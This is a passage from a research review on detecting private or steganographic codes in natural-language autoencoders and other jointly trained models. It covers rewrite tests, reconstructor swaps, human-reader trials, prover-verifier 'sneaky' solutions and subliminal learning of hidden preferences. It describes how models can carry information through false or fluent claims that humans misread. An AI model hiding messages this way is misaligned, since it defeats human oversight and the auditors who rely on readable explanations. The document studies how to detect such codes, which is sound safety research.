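Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions from the autoencoders for Claude models, translated them into French or shuffled their bullet points, then gave the new versions to the original reconstructor. If the verbalizer had hidden information in its wording or the order of its points, these changes should have destroyed some of it and lowered the fraction of variance explained (FVE). They report only small drops, which did not grow as training went on.

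Two other kinds of rewrite did much more damage. One removed contradictory claims to make the description more coherent, and the other condensed it to two or three sentences. The losses may also have grown late in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't count this as clear evidence of hidden information, because both rewrites remove content that any reader could have used. It isn't evidence against hidden information either, since a contradictory claim is a natural place for a code like "mirror".

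A rewrite test changes the message and keeps the decoder. A swap test keeps the message and changes the decoder. They can give different answers about the same code, as the key game shows:

| Code | Rewrite "Attic" as "the loft", same decoder | Keep "Attic", English-speaking outsider |
|---|---|---|
| "Attic" means the attic | No loss | No loss |
| The capital A also identifies the shelf | The decoder loses the shelf | The outsider misses the shelf |
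| "Attic" means the cellar | Possibly no loss | The outsider goes to the wrong room |

The last row matters most for natural-language autoencoders. A reconstructor built from a language model already treats "attic" and "loft" as near-synonyms, so if it has learned that "attic" means the cellar, it may well react to "loft" the same way. Similarly, it might get the same hidden information from "mirror" and its French translation, "miroir". Rewriting is a good test for information carried by a text's form, but it can miss codes that use false claims, the kind Dingeto found.

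A rewrite can also lower the score when there is no code. The reconstructor was trained on one style of English and may do worse with another, or the rewriter may leave out a detail. A researcher could measure this effect by rewriting ordinary summaries in the same way and checking how much the reconstructor's score drops.

### Rewrites of a released Qwen autoencoder

Dingeto applied a wider range of changes to the descriptions from a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model:

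| Change to the description | Reconstruction score | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Function words masked | 0.72 | 85% |
| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 | 83% |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 | 37% |
| Content words masked | 0.04 | 4% |

Paraphrasing the descriptions removes only 11% of the score, while masking their content words removes nearly all of it. A code based on punctuation or small function words would have produced the opposite pattern. The 11% loss could come from a code in the wording, but it could equally come from small changes in meaning or an unfamiliar style. Style does seem to affect this reconstructor, which scored only 0.27 when Dingeto gave it the original text instead of a description.

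Denamganaï, in a draft from October 2026, also tested a released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder, using one checkpoint and 60 conversations. Another Qwen model rewrote each description without changing its meaning. Denamganaï measured how far the rewrite moved the reconstruction, as a fraction of the distance to the reconstruction from a different conversation's description. The median rewrite moved it by 2.1% of that distance, and shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%.

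Some losses were much larger than the median. In 5% of cases, the rewrite moved the reconstruction by more than 25%, even though a language-model judge had found that such rewrites preserved the meaning. Denamganaï notes that a person could not identify these rewrites by reading them. The averages are also less favourable than the median. A light paraphrase increased the angle between the rebuilt and true activations by 1.78 degrees on average, while substituting another conversation's description increased it by 23.86 degrees, so the paraphrase did about 7% as much damage.

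Denamganaï also compared the outside model's paraphrases with versions in which the verbalizer's own next-best words replaced a similar share of the original words. The outside paraphrases did slightly more damage (0.073 on the same scale, with a standard error of 0.034). This could be a small private preference for the verbalizer's vocabulary, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one comparison on one checkpoint.

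Denamganaï concludes from the larger effect of shuffling that any convention the pair shares must concern word order. But word order also carries meaning in ordinary English. "The user corrects the assistant" and "the assistant corrects the user" contain the same words, and even a competent reader could not tell them apart after a shuffle. Part of the loss in both studies would therefore be expected even if the text were plain English.

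### Descriptions that differ in one claim

Rewrites preserve claims, so they don't show whether the released Qwen autoencoder uses false claims as a code. Changing the claims tests this more directly. Denamganaï had the pair's own reconstructor turn two descriptions into vectors, and the description whose vector was closer to the real activation won. The verbalizer's original description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of activations from other conversations.

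It did much worse against rivals that differed in only one claim. For example, one rival changed "trademark" to "copyright" in the claim that the user was asking about trademark compliance. The original won 60.2% of these comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations. The 95% interval, 47.1% to 72.8%, includes the 50% expected by chance. Changing one claim increased the reconstruction error by only 0.06 degrees on average, about a thirtieth of the effect of a light paraphrase.

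Denamganaï assumes for this test that the original description is true, which may make the result look worse than it is. Natural-language autoencoders often get details wrong. If the original claim was already false, the rival description replaced one false claim with another, and there was no reason for the original to win. The main result includes only the 48% of one-claim edits that the judge found had changed the meaning, but this check doesn't establish that the original claim was right.

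The small effect of each edit is some evidence against private codes, though. If "trademark" had been a code word like "mirror", replacing it should have damaged the reconstruction whether or not the claim was true. Dingeto's flips provide similar evidence. The reconstruction depended on between 1.6% and 4.2% of 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from the released Qwen autoencoder, according to the threshold used. In the story experiments, it depended on more than half of the claims in the slots with codes.

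The low percentages partly reflect an insensitive test. In a control where Dingeto knew that the activation contained a certain topic, the method detected it only 28% of the time. A long description also has many claims, so each one probably contributes less than a slot in a five-word story summary. Poor edits can inflate the percentages. One editor model that Dingeto tried often changed more than the intended claim, which made about seven times as many claims look grounded. The results above come from a better editor, whose changes were valid 99.3% of the time.

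These flips are therefore evidence against codes that depend on single words or claims, but they could miss a code spread across a whole description. Denamganaï estimates that about 62 tokens would have to change to move the reconstruction as far as it already is from the true activation. Information seems to be spread widely through the text, and changing one claim at a time can't show how much of that information an outsider would understand.

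The results also support the argument in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation. A description can pass every test for private codes and still be wrong about trademarks.

### Reading the descriptions with another model

The obvious next step would be to swap reconstructors between independently trained autoencoders for the same model. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained several versions of an autoencoder for Qwen3-8B with three seeds each, which provides most of what this test requires. They compared how well autoencoders from different seeds did on auditing tasks, but did not report swapping reconstructors between them.

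Bazzani and Mossing did use a different kind of outside reader, Claude Opus 4.8, which had played no part in the joint training of these pairs. It read the descriptions and tried to infer facts about the original text or the target model, such as a writer's native language or a word the model had learned to keep secret. Scores on all the tasks they tracked improved sharply over the first 100 training steps, so joint training was adding information that an outsider could read.

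After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for working out when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem. The later improvements must have come from something these two tasks didn't measure. A private code is one possible explanation. Bazzani and Mossing suggest a simpler one, that the verbalizer replaces details that matter to an auditor with details that help more in rebuilding the activation.

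One such strategy is to quote the original text. In a variant where the verbalizer received activations from twelve consecutive positions, its longest exact quotation averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 in the basic version. A reconstructor given only the text's last twelve tokens instead of a description reached an FVE of 0.64, while the twelve-position variant reached about 0.8. Anyone can read a quotation, so quoting isn't a private code, but an auditor who already has the text learns little from it.

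Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding the verbalizer during a final 50 steps for claims that Opus judged accurate. Opus no longer counts as a held-out reader for that version, because its judgments influenced the encoder. The comparison over the course of training doesn't include this phase.

The closest thing to a swap test on released autoencoders is work by Anurin, summarised by Denamganaï. Anurin found that descriptions from one model's verbalizer remained usable by another model's reconstructor, but with a loss equivalent to undoing roughly 20 to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. For scale, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised the FVE of an autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B from 0.38 to 0.71, so losing 20 to 60% of that gain would lower the FVE by between 0.07 and 0.20.

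This could be a sizeable swap gap, but some of the loss may be unrelated to codes. Two language models represent the same text differently, and a description that fits one model's activation may leave out something important in the other's. A competence check on ordinary summaries would help separate the two causes. The result does show that much of the text's value carries over to a reconstructor from a different pair.

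### Why did the story models develop codes?

The systems' results differ partly because the tests differed. Dingeto swapped reconstructors in the story and marketplace experiments, while the released Qwen autoencoder was tested with flips and rewrites. But both systems were tested with flips, and the gap between more than half of the claims and about 2% is too large to ignore.

Dingeto attributes the low figure for the released system to missing content, since the activation at one position seems to hold few of the specific facts that the descriptions mention. After correction for chance, a probe recovered about 6% of the specifics, compared with about 18% for the general topic. This helps explain why the reconstructor makes so little use of true details, but it can't explain the absence of codes, because in the stories the pair put codes in slots whose content was entirely missing from the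 activation.

How much the verbalizer can say in public language may matter more. The story verbalizer could only fill in five slots, so it couldn't openly describe anything else about the activation. As with CycleGAN, the pair could get a better score by sending the rest through a hidden channel. A verbalizer that writes several paragraphs of free text can state additional information openly. If this explanation is right, codes should become less common when the story verbalizer has room to describe the filler sentences. But it can't be the whole explanation, because codes also disappeared with the same five slots when the main facts became easier to read.

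The anchor to English is another difference, but a smaller one than it first appears, because the story pairs also started with correct descriptions and still developed codes. Released systems may also use a KL penalty to keep the verbalizer close to its starting version, but "mirror" is as normal a word as "compass" in these descriptions. If the starting verbalizer was unsure of the object and gave both words a similar probability, the KL penalty for choosing one of them to carry a code would be small.

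In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner tested how much depends on the starting descriptions by training a Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder that started with implausible statements instead of plausible guesses about the text. According to Denamganaï's summary, 99.3% of its statements were still implausible after reinforcement learning, yet its FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the standard version. Whether this autoencoder had a private code depends on what an outsider could learn from its statements. Any reader could still learn from an implausible claim about a French king that the text is about French history, and only a held-out reader could show how much of the 0.68 came from such clues.

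Scale is the hardest factor to assess, because it changes along with all the others. The story model's activations have 256 numbers, Pythia-160M's have 768, and Qwen2.5-7B's have 3,584. Pythia-160M shows the signature of a code, but there is no swap to confirm it. Larger verbalizers describe things better in English, but they are probably also better at learning a subtle code if the reward favours one.

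More training could also change these results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each improvement takes many more steps than the last. The quality of the writing declined steadily as training continued. They expect that enough optimisation would produce steganography, although they saw no sign of it growing in their rewrite tests during the runs they completed.

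## What do human readers add?

For a natural-language autoencoder, a person is the held-out decoder whose score matters most. But people are slow and expensive, make mistakes, and learn during the test, so a human check needs more careful design than a swap between two networks.

### Decoding a message and rating it

In a human decoding check, readers see the message and nothing else that could give away the state. They name the state or pick it from a list, and the researcher scores their answer against the true state. In the eight-room game, a person reads "attic", names a room and scores a point if the key is there.

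Nobody can write down the thousands of numbers in an activation, so for a natural-language autoencoder it is more practical to have human readers choose from a list. A researcher could show a reader the description and four passages, and ask which passage the language model was reading. The passages should be close alternatives. If one is about a forest and the others are about tax, football and cooking, the reader can find the right one from the general topic, even if every detail in the description belongs to a code. If all four are about a girl in a forest and differ only in what she carries, a description with "mirror" in place of "compass", like the one in Dingeto's story experiment, would lead the reader to the wrong passage.

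Many evaluations ask people to rate how clear, fluent or plausible a text is. Ratings can catch gibberish, but "The key is in the attic" is a clear sentence even when the key is in the cellar. Raters who know where the key is would notice that the sentence is false, but they couldn't tell whether it was part of a code or an error.

The other precautions for swap tests still apply. The researcher needs the chance level, the co-trained decoder's score on the same messages, and the readers' score on messages that people wrote.

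### Twenty questions with a person

In *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017) tested whether agents that get better at communicating with each other also get better at communicating with people. In their game, an answering agent sees a secret photograph. A person reads a one-sentence caption, asks the agent nine questions, and then picks photographs from a pool until they find the secret one. The number of guesses measures how well the person and agent communicate, with fewer guesses indicating better communication.

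They compared two versions of the answering agent. The first had learned to imitate human answers, and the second had also been trained jointly with a questioning agent afterward, using reinforcement learning. In earlier work by Das and colleagues, this joint training had improved the secret photograph's average rank from roughly 1,000 to roughly 500 in a pool of about 10,000.

People played 560 games, half with each version. The table gives the average number of guesses, with machine questioners for comparison:

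| Questioner | Answerer trained by imitation | Answerer after joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.86 | 7.19 |
| Machine trained by imitation | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Machine after joint training | 4.7 | 4.7 |

People did slightly worse with the jointly trained answerer, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that the gain between machines did not carry over to teams of humans and machines.

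This is weak evidence of a private code, though. When a machine asked the questions, replacing the answerer saved at most 0.3 guesses, while replacing the questioner saved 0.6 to 0.9. Most of the machines' gain therefore came from the questioner, a role that people filled in the human teams. The 95% intervals for the two human averages extend about half a guess either way, so the trial could easily have missed a true improvement of 0.3. It does show that a better self-play score doesn't guarantee a better partner for people.

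### "Mike has a hat"

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) provides a clearer case. A speaker describes one of two similar cartoon scenes, and a listener has to pick it out, so guessing would score 0.50. The researchers collected 400 human answers for each speaker and compared them with the answers of two machine listeners: one that had trained jointly with the speaker, and a fixed listener that had learned from human captions beforehand and did not change.

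| Speaker | Co-trained listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the game | 0.98 | not reported | 0.50 |
| Learned only from captions | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Learned from both, light weight on captions | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Learned from both, heavy weight on captions | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Picks from a caption model's suggestions | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Picks suggestions using a model of the listener | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

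The first speaker did best with its own listener and was useless to people, as one would expect of arbitrary symbols. The speakers in the middle of the table are more interesting because they had learned English, yet people still scored about 0.2 below the co-trained listener. Poor reading can't explain a gap that large, because people scored 0.81 on human captions chosen at random, and 0.97 in a small trial where another person chose the caption to distinguish the two scenes.

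Fluency was a poor predictor of how well people understood a speaker. A separate language model gave similar log-probabilities to messages from the heavily weighted speaker (−10.7) and the speaker in the last row (−10.0), yet people scored 0.69 with the first and 0.86 with the second. Some fluent messages used words with changed meanings. For example, one speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree", apparently using "tree" to mean the ground.

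Lazaridou and colleagues then removed false and ungrammatical messages altogether by letting a speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target scene. They varied how much of the two networks joint training could change:

| What joint training could change | Co-trained listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| How the speaker chooses a caption | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Also how the speaker processes images | 0.92 | 0.90 |
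| Also how the listener processes images | 0.96 | 0.88 |

In one test the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. People could only guess, but the co-trained listener picked correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair were using the sentence to signal something beyond its words, such as a yellow hat or darker pixels. The drop in the human score is only about two standard errors if each figure comes from 400 independent answers. The stronger evidence is that the listener went from 4 points behind people to 8 points ahead.

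Even a rater who could see the target scene would have had no reason to mark down "Mike has a hat", because the sentence is fluent and true. The failure appears only when a reader has to choose between two scenes in which Mike has a hat.

### Forty-five seconds per solution

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied longer texts, namely worked solutions to grade-school maths problems written by language models. People read a problem and a solution and had 45 seconds to decide whether the solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. In the main trial, 75 people made 15,983 judgements.

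The readers were checking solutions, which is a little different from decoding them. They could see the problem, so in principle they could ignore a confusing solution and work out the answer themselves, though the time limit made that harder.

In one study, a model rewarded only for correct answers got better at maths, but people became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answers were right. No decoder had trained with the model, so this isn't a private code between a pair, but it shows that text can stop being useful to people while the model's score rises.

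Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model together with a much smaller verifier that learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In a helpful role, the model was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in a "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that did. Over successive rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these were about as easy to judge as the starting model's. More of them were correct than the starting model's, but fewer than when the model was rewarded for correctness alone. The people had played no part in the training, so they were held-out readers of text that the model had learned to write for a machine verifier.

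The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch over training, but this result comes from a pilot with a weaker design than the main trial. Ten people read the solutions in order of training round over a month, so practice or fatigue could have produced the trend. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they assigned solutions at random in the main trial.

### Trials since 2025

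*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* trained speakers through model listeners that estimated where a person would look while hearing a description, and also tested the speakers with people. Human success rose from 75.2% to as much as 80.0%, and the average description shrank from 15.4 words to 4.0. The human scores make it unlikely that the shorter descriptions were a private shorthand. Training through a machine listener can evidently make messages better for people, at least when the listener imitates how people listen.

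*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) looked for codes more directly. A GPT model described an invented flag, and 15 people chose among ten flags using only their knowledge of ordinary language. In the covert condition, the messages were supposed to be hard for outsiders to interpret. The machine scores are averages over four models that, like the people, did not know the sender's language:

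| Condition | Length of message | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Five words | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Efficient | One word | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Covert | Five words | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The paper concludes that models can develop variants of language that models interpret more easily than people do. Its results support this only slightly. People scored 5 points above the models on natural messages, 4 points below them on efficient ones and 2 below on covert ones. Even if each person had judged 20 flags per condition, the human score of 0.43 would have a standard error of about 3 points. The drop in the human score from 0.85 to 0.43 is much larger than these gaps, but it isn't evidence of a code that favours machines, since the models' scores fell too. Both fell because one word is too little to describe most flags.

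### How many messages should people read?

Suppose people read 60 randomly chosen messages and decode all of them correctly. If a proportion p of all messages would defeat a reader, the chance of seeing no failures in n messages is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 60 messages this is about 5%. A perfect result therefore leaves room for a code in one message out of twenty.

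The same formula gives the sample needed to find a rare code. If the pair uses a code in 1 message out of 100, then

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298,$$

so a researcher needs about 300 messages for a 95% chance that the code appears at least once. A sample of 60 would include it only 45% of the time. And appearing is not the same as being caught. If readers get the right answer by luck in half of the coded messages, the sample has to double to about 600.

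Asking five people to read the same 60 messages produces 300 answers, but the chance that the sample includes the code is still 45%. To find rare codes, it's better to spend the readers' time on new messages.

This arithmetic assumes, too optimistically, that readers never fail on public messages. In the small trial by Lazaridou and colleagues, people made mistakes 3% of the time even when another person had picked the best caption. At that rate, readers would fail on about two of 60 public messages, and would get all 60 right only 16% of the time. Comparing overall failure rates helps little when the code is rare. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between 4% and 3%, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 5,300 encoder messages and as many human ones.

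A cheaper approach is to give each message that a reader gets wrong to several more readers. Few of them will repeat a careless slip, but a changed meaning should mislead nearly all of them. The researcher can then check whether the co-trained decoder correctly reads the messages that nearly everyone got wrong.

### Agreement, expertise and practice

Agreement between human readers indicates whether a message has a clear public meaning, but only scoring their answers against the truth can show whether that meaning is right. If the encoder uses "attic" to mean the cellar, every English speaker will go to the attic, so the readers will agree perfectly and all be wrong. If the message is gibberish, their answers should scatter.

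The readers should know about as much as the people who will eventually rely on the messages. A description that mentions a "Sicilian defence" may baffle someone who doesn't play chess, but it isn't a private code. If experts can decode a message that other readers can't, technical vocabulary is the likely explanation. But an expert who has spent months reading one encoder's messages may have learned the code, much like a fresh decoder trained on them, and no longer counts as held-out.

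People can learn within a single session. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) had pairs of people play a 24-turn word game in which the same targets came up six times. Their success rose and their messages got shorter as they settled on conventions. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compared 42 human pairs with 45 pairs of models in a repeated game. The human pairs needed steadily fewer turns per correct guess, while the model pairs barely changed. A person's twentieth answer may therefore reflect practice that a model would not have gained, and only the first few answers are close to zero-shot.

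The three older trials used different methods to limit how much readers could adapt. Chattopadhyay and colleagues let each person play only ten games, because players who became much more familiar with the answerer than others could bias the results. Lazaridou and colleagues mixed messages from similar speakers so that readers couldn't adapt to any one of them. Kirchner and colleagues gave no feedback and capped each person's work at four hours.

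They also excluded four people whose judgements were no better than chance. That rule would be dangerous in a test for private codes, because even a competent reader may well score at chance on coded messages. Any exclusions should be based on how well readers do on human-written messages.

Readers can also guess from context. In the photograph game, people first guessed from the caption alone, before asking anything, which gives a baseline for how much the answers added. A decoding check can set a similar baseline by showing some readers the alternatives without a message. If they pick the right passage out of four 40% of the time, the scores of readers who see the message should be compared with 40% rather than 25%.

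Using human readers doesn't have to be very expensive. The 560 photograph games cost $280 in base pay, at roughly $10 an hour, plus at most $168 in bonuses. The maths trial involved up to 200 hours of judging. If a person needs three minutes to read a description of an activation and choose among four passages, 300 descriptions take 15 hours. Expert readers would cost more per hour, though recruiting enough of them may be a bigger problem than their pay.

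### Models as stand-ins for people

A model can read every message, so researchers often use one in place of people. In the experiments of Lazaridou and colleagues, the fixed listener was a good substitute at first. Its scores predicted human success, and for several speakers in their table the two are identical. The researchers then used it to train new speakers:

| Speaker | Before: fixed listener | Before: people | After: fixed listener | After: people |
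|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks from a caption model's suggestions | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Learned from both, light weight on captions | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

"Before" refers to speakers trained with their own co-trained listeners, and "after" to speakers trained with the fixed listener. With the first speaker, human scores rose too, but by less than half as much as the fixed listener's. With the other, the fixed listener's score rose by 9 points while the human score fell by 3, a drop small enough to be due to chance. In both cases, the fixed listener's score came to overstate how well people understood the speaker once that score was used as the reward.

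Kirchner and colleagues had more success using a stand-in as the trainer, but its size mattered. Verifiers with about a thousandth of the main model's computing power worked well. A verifier a tenth of that size made training unstable, and one as large as the main model led to solutions that were hard to read, possibly because of poorly chosen settings. In another version, they rewarded the model only for convincing the verifier. The verifier became harder to fool, but people became no better at judging the solutions, although that result comes from the flawed pilot.

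Two recent papers use machine readers to measure how legible model reasoning is. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tests whether a weaker model can continue partial reasoning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) hides the maths problem, shows a machine reader the reasoning up to just before the answer, and asks for the final number. The reader can't solve the hidden problem independently, so this is close to a decoding check. A person could take the same test, and a few hundred human answers would show how well the machine scores predict human ones.

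Denamganaï's draft has no human readers. It uses a less obvious stand-in, the verbalizer's own co-trained reconstructor, which Denamganaï argues gives an upper bound on what a person could get from the descriptions. The reconstructor shares any private conventions with the verbalizer, and it can compare each candidate description with the real activation, which a person never sees. If the reconstructor can't distinguish a true description from a false one, a person presumably can't either.

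A high score from the co-trained reconstructor would not show that human readers could do as well, because a private code would also produce a high score. A low score is more informative, but there are reasons to doubt that it is a true upper bound on how well people would score.

Co-trained listeners sometimes do worse than people, because a network can be bad at understanding good English. When Lazaridou and colleagues used human captions chosen to distinguish the two scenes, the listener trained on them scored 0.73 and people scored 0.87.

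The reconstructor's score may also not use everything the reconstructor has extracted. Denamganaï trained a small probe on the reconstructor's output to separate original descriptions from versions with superficial changes. The probe succeeded 90.3% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the reconstructor's similarity score. Denamganaï hasn't yet tried the probe on descriptions with one false claim, so the near-chance result on those could partly reflect how they were scored.

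The test as it stands would also be trivial for a person. The "true" candidate is the verbalizer's description word for word, so anyone who had read the description could find it by matching the text. Denamganaï acknowledges that the message and the right answer are identical, and notes that paraphrases by an outsider would avoid the problem. A human trial would need such paraphrases and a check that the original description was true.

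Denamganaï also notes that the bound concerns the information in the text, though a reader with limited computing power might get more from an explanation than from the raw activation. This applies to people, who can't make sense of a list of 3,584 numbers.

Stand-in decoders are probably most useful for deciding which messages people should read. A held-out model can go through thousands of messages and flag those it decodes much worse than the co-trained decoder does, and people can then try to decode them. But people also need to read a random sample of the unflagged messages, because this comparison would miss a code that every model can read.

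## What if all the decoders share the code?

If the held-out decoder shares the pair's code, the swap gap is close to zero, even when nobody else can read the messages.

Suppose the encoder and decoder in the key game both start as copies of one language model, whose original training led it to treat "attic" as a word for the cellar in notes with a bold heading. During joint training, the encoder could learn to write "attic" under a bold heading when the key is in the cellar, and the co-trained decoder would go to the cellar. A fresh copy of the model, which has never seen the pair's messages, would go there too. Both decoders would score 1.00 and the swap gap would be zero, even though an English speaker would search the attic.

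A competence check would expose this code only if the human-written notes also had bold headings. If the notes lack them, both copies read "attic" normally and pass the check.

### Copies of one model

Natural-language autoencoders trained with different seeds still share a base model and training summaries written by Claude, so a held-out reconstructor could inherit a code from either.

Suppose Claude tends to write "encyclopedic tone" when it summarises passages that contain dates. Every reconstructor trained on those summaries will learn to rebuild the representation of a date from that phrase, but a person reading it won't learn that the passage contained a date. The codes that Dingeto's swaps exposed had developed during the joint training of one pair, but this one would be in both reconstructors before joint training began.

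Models that judge the descriptions can also share a lineage with the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract and judge the claims in descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations. For a different task, they used an automated grader to decide whether a description showed that the target model suspected it was being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the grader wasn't relying on a hidden meaning for that task, although high agreement is easier to reach if most descriptions fall into one category.

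### Numbers that pass on a love of cats

Subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is the most striking evidence that models of one lineage share hidden associations. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model an instruction that says it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often says cats.

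How often the student names the cat depends heavily on how it is trained. Many experiments use LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and learns a small update to add to them. The update's rank sets how many directions it can use. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), a student trained on 25,800 number sequences named the cat 87% of the time with a rank of one, but 3% of the time with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight.

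Nief and colleagues found that the effect peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, and concluded that it was an artefact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues dispute this because, when they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect fell steadily as the rank rose, and full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more data to produce it than LoRA with a rank of two. They suggest that constraints on training push the student towards simpler solutions, which express the teacher's preference more strongly.

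The effect also occurs with ordinary prose. The preprint *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when they learned from faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, and by 18.1 when the text contradicted that preference. The teachers and students shared a model. This suggests that a faithful paraphrase can preserve or add a signal that depends on the paraphraser's lineage, so rewrite tests should use a model from another lineage.

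Researchers have several explanations for what carries the signal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues found the transfer depends on the few positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Masking those positions removed most of the transfer.

In small models, the frequencies of the numbers alone can transmit part of the teacher's preference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched their frequencies but had no meaningful order. Students based on Pythia-160M still acquired 40 to 92% of the original preference gain, while students based on OLMo-1B acquired 5 to 36%. A person who counted the numbers could notice that some were too common, but couldn't tell from the counts that the teacher liked cats.

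### Why a shared starting point helps

As Tang and colleagues summarise it, Cloud and colleagues' theory is that when a student and teacher start with the same weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves it in a direction aligned with the teacher. A simplified calculation shows why.

Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + εΔ the teacher's weights, where Δ is the change that gave the teacher its preference and ε is small. On an input x, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about εJΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The student starts at θ₀ and takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half its squared distance from the teacher's output. Its weights change by

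$$\delta = \eta\,\varepsilon\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

This product cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting weights has different derivatives, and most of its error comes from differences between the two base models, so its step need not be related to Δ.

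In the cat experiment, an instruction gives the teacher its preference, and the teacher's weights stay the same. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites evidence that adding a fixed vector to the model's activations closely approximates the effect of such an instruction, and that the student learns a similar vector.

### How much do the models have to share?

Cloud and colleagues did not find transfer between independently initialised models, which suggested that shared starting weights might be necessary. Tang and colleagues have since found transfer without them, although it is usually much weaker. They trained thousands of small students and compared them with controls that had learned from the numbers of a teacher without the preference. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median gain among those students:

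| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The transfer in the bottom rows is real. With different starting weights and data order, 5,010 students beat every control, whereas chance would produce more than 586 only 5% of the time. But the median gain is less than a fortieth of that within one model. This understates the difference, because the medians leave out students that failed to beat every control.

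When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, however, Tang and colleagues found that the preference transferred about as well between models from different training runs as between identical ones. The probabilities included those for animal names, which mean the same thing to any model with a similar vocabulary. When the researchers used only the teacher's most likely tokens and removed the animal names, almost none of the preference passed from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M, but some still passed between copies of the same model. The meaningful part of the signal seems to transfer between different models much more easily than the rest.

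Researchers can also be wrong about what their models share. The PolyPythia collection includes models that were supposed to have different starting weights, but Tang and colleagues found that they did not and had to train two replacements. A swap test between the published models would have used decoders that were less independent than described.

### Training on messages and reading them

A student in these experiments trains on thousands of the teacher's outputs, which changes its weights, whereas a held-out decoder never trains on the encoder's messages. To test whether a copy of the teacher can read the numbers, a researcher would have to put them in the copy's prompt, leave its weights unchanged, and see whether it could identify the animal.

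The numbers don't seem to be readable in this way. Feng and colleagues say that human readers and language-model judges find little or no trace of the preference in the training data from such experiments. In a related experiment called phantom transfer, teachers with a preference answered ordinary questions, and researchers filtered out any references to the preference. It still passed to other model families. Feng and colleagues report that the filtered answers contained subtle clues, which people and models could often identify. Transfer between model families may therefore depend partly on information that outsiders can read.

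Subliminal learning is still relevant to swap tests. One explanation for it, which Feng and colleagues attribute to Zur and colleagues, is that some tokens are entangled, so raising the probability of "owl" in a model also raises the probability of certain unrelated tokens. The base model has this association before the student trains. If a reconstructor also associated those tokens with owls, a verbalizer could use them to signal an owl, and a frozen copy of the reconstructor would decode them correctly. The experiments with numbers don't show that joint training ever produces such a code.

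The held-out reconstructor's training data is a more immediate concern. If it learns from descriptions written by a model of the same lineage, they could pass on associations that no reader would notice. Descriptions written by people would avoid this.

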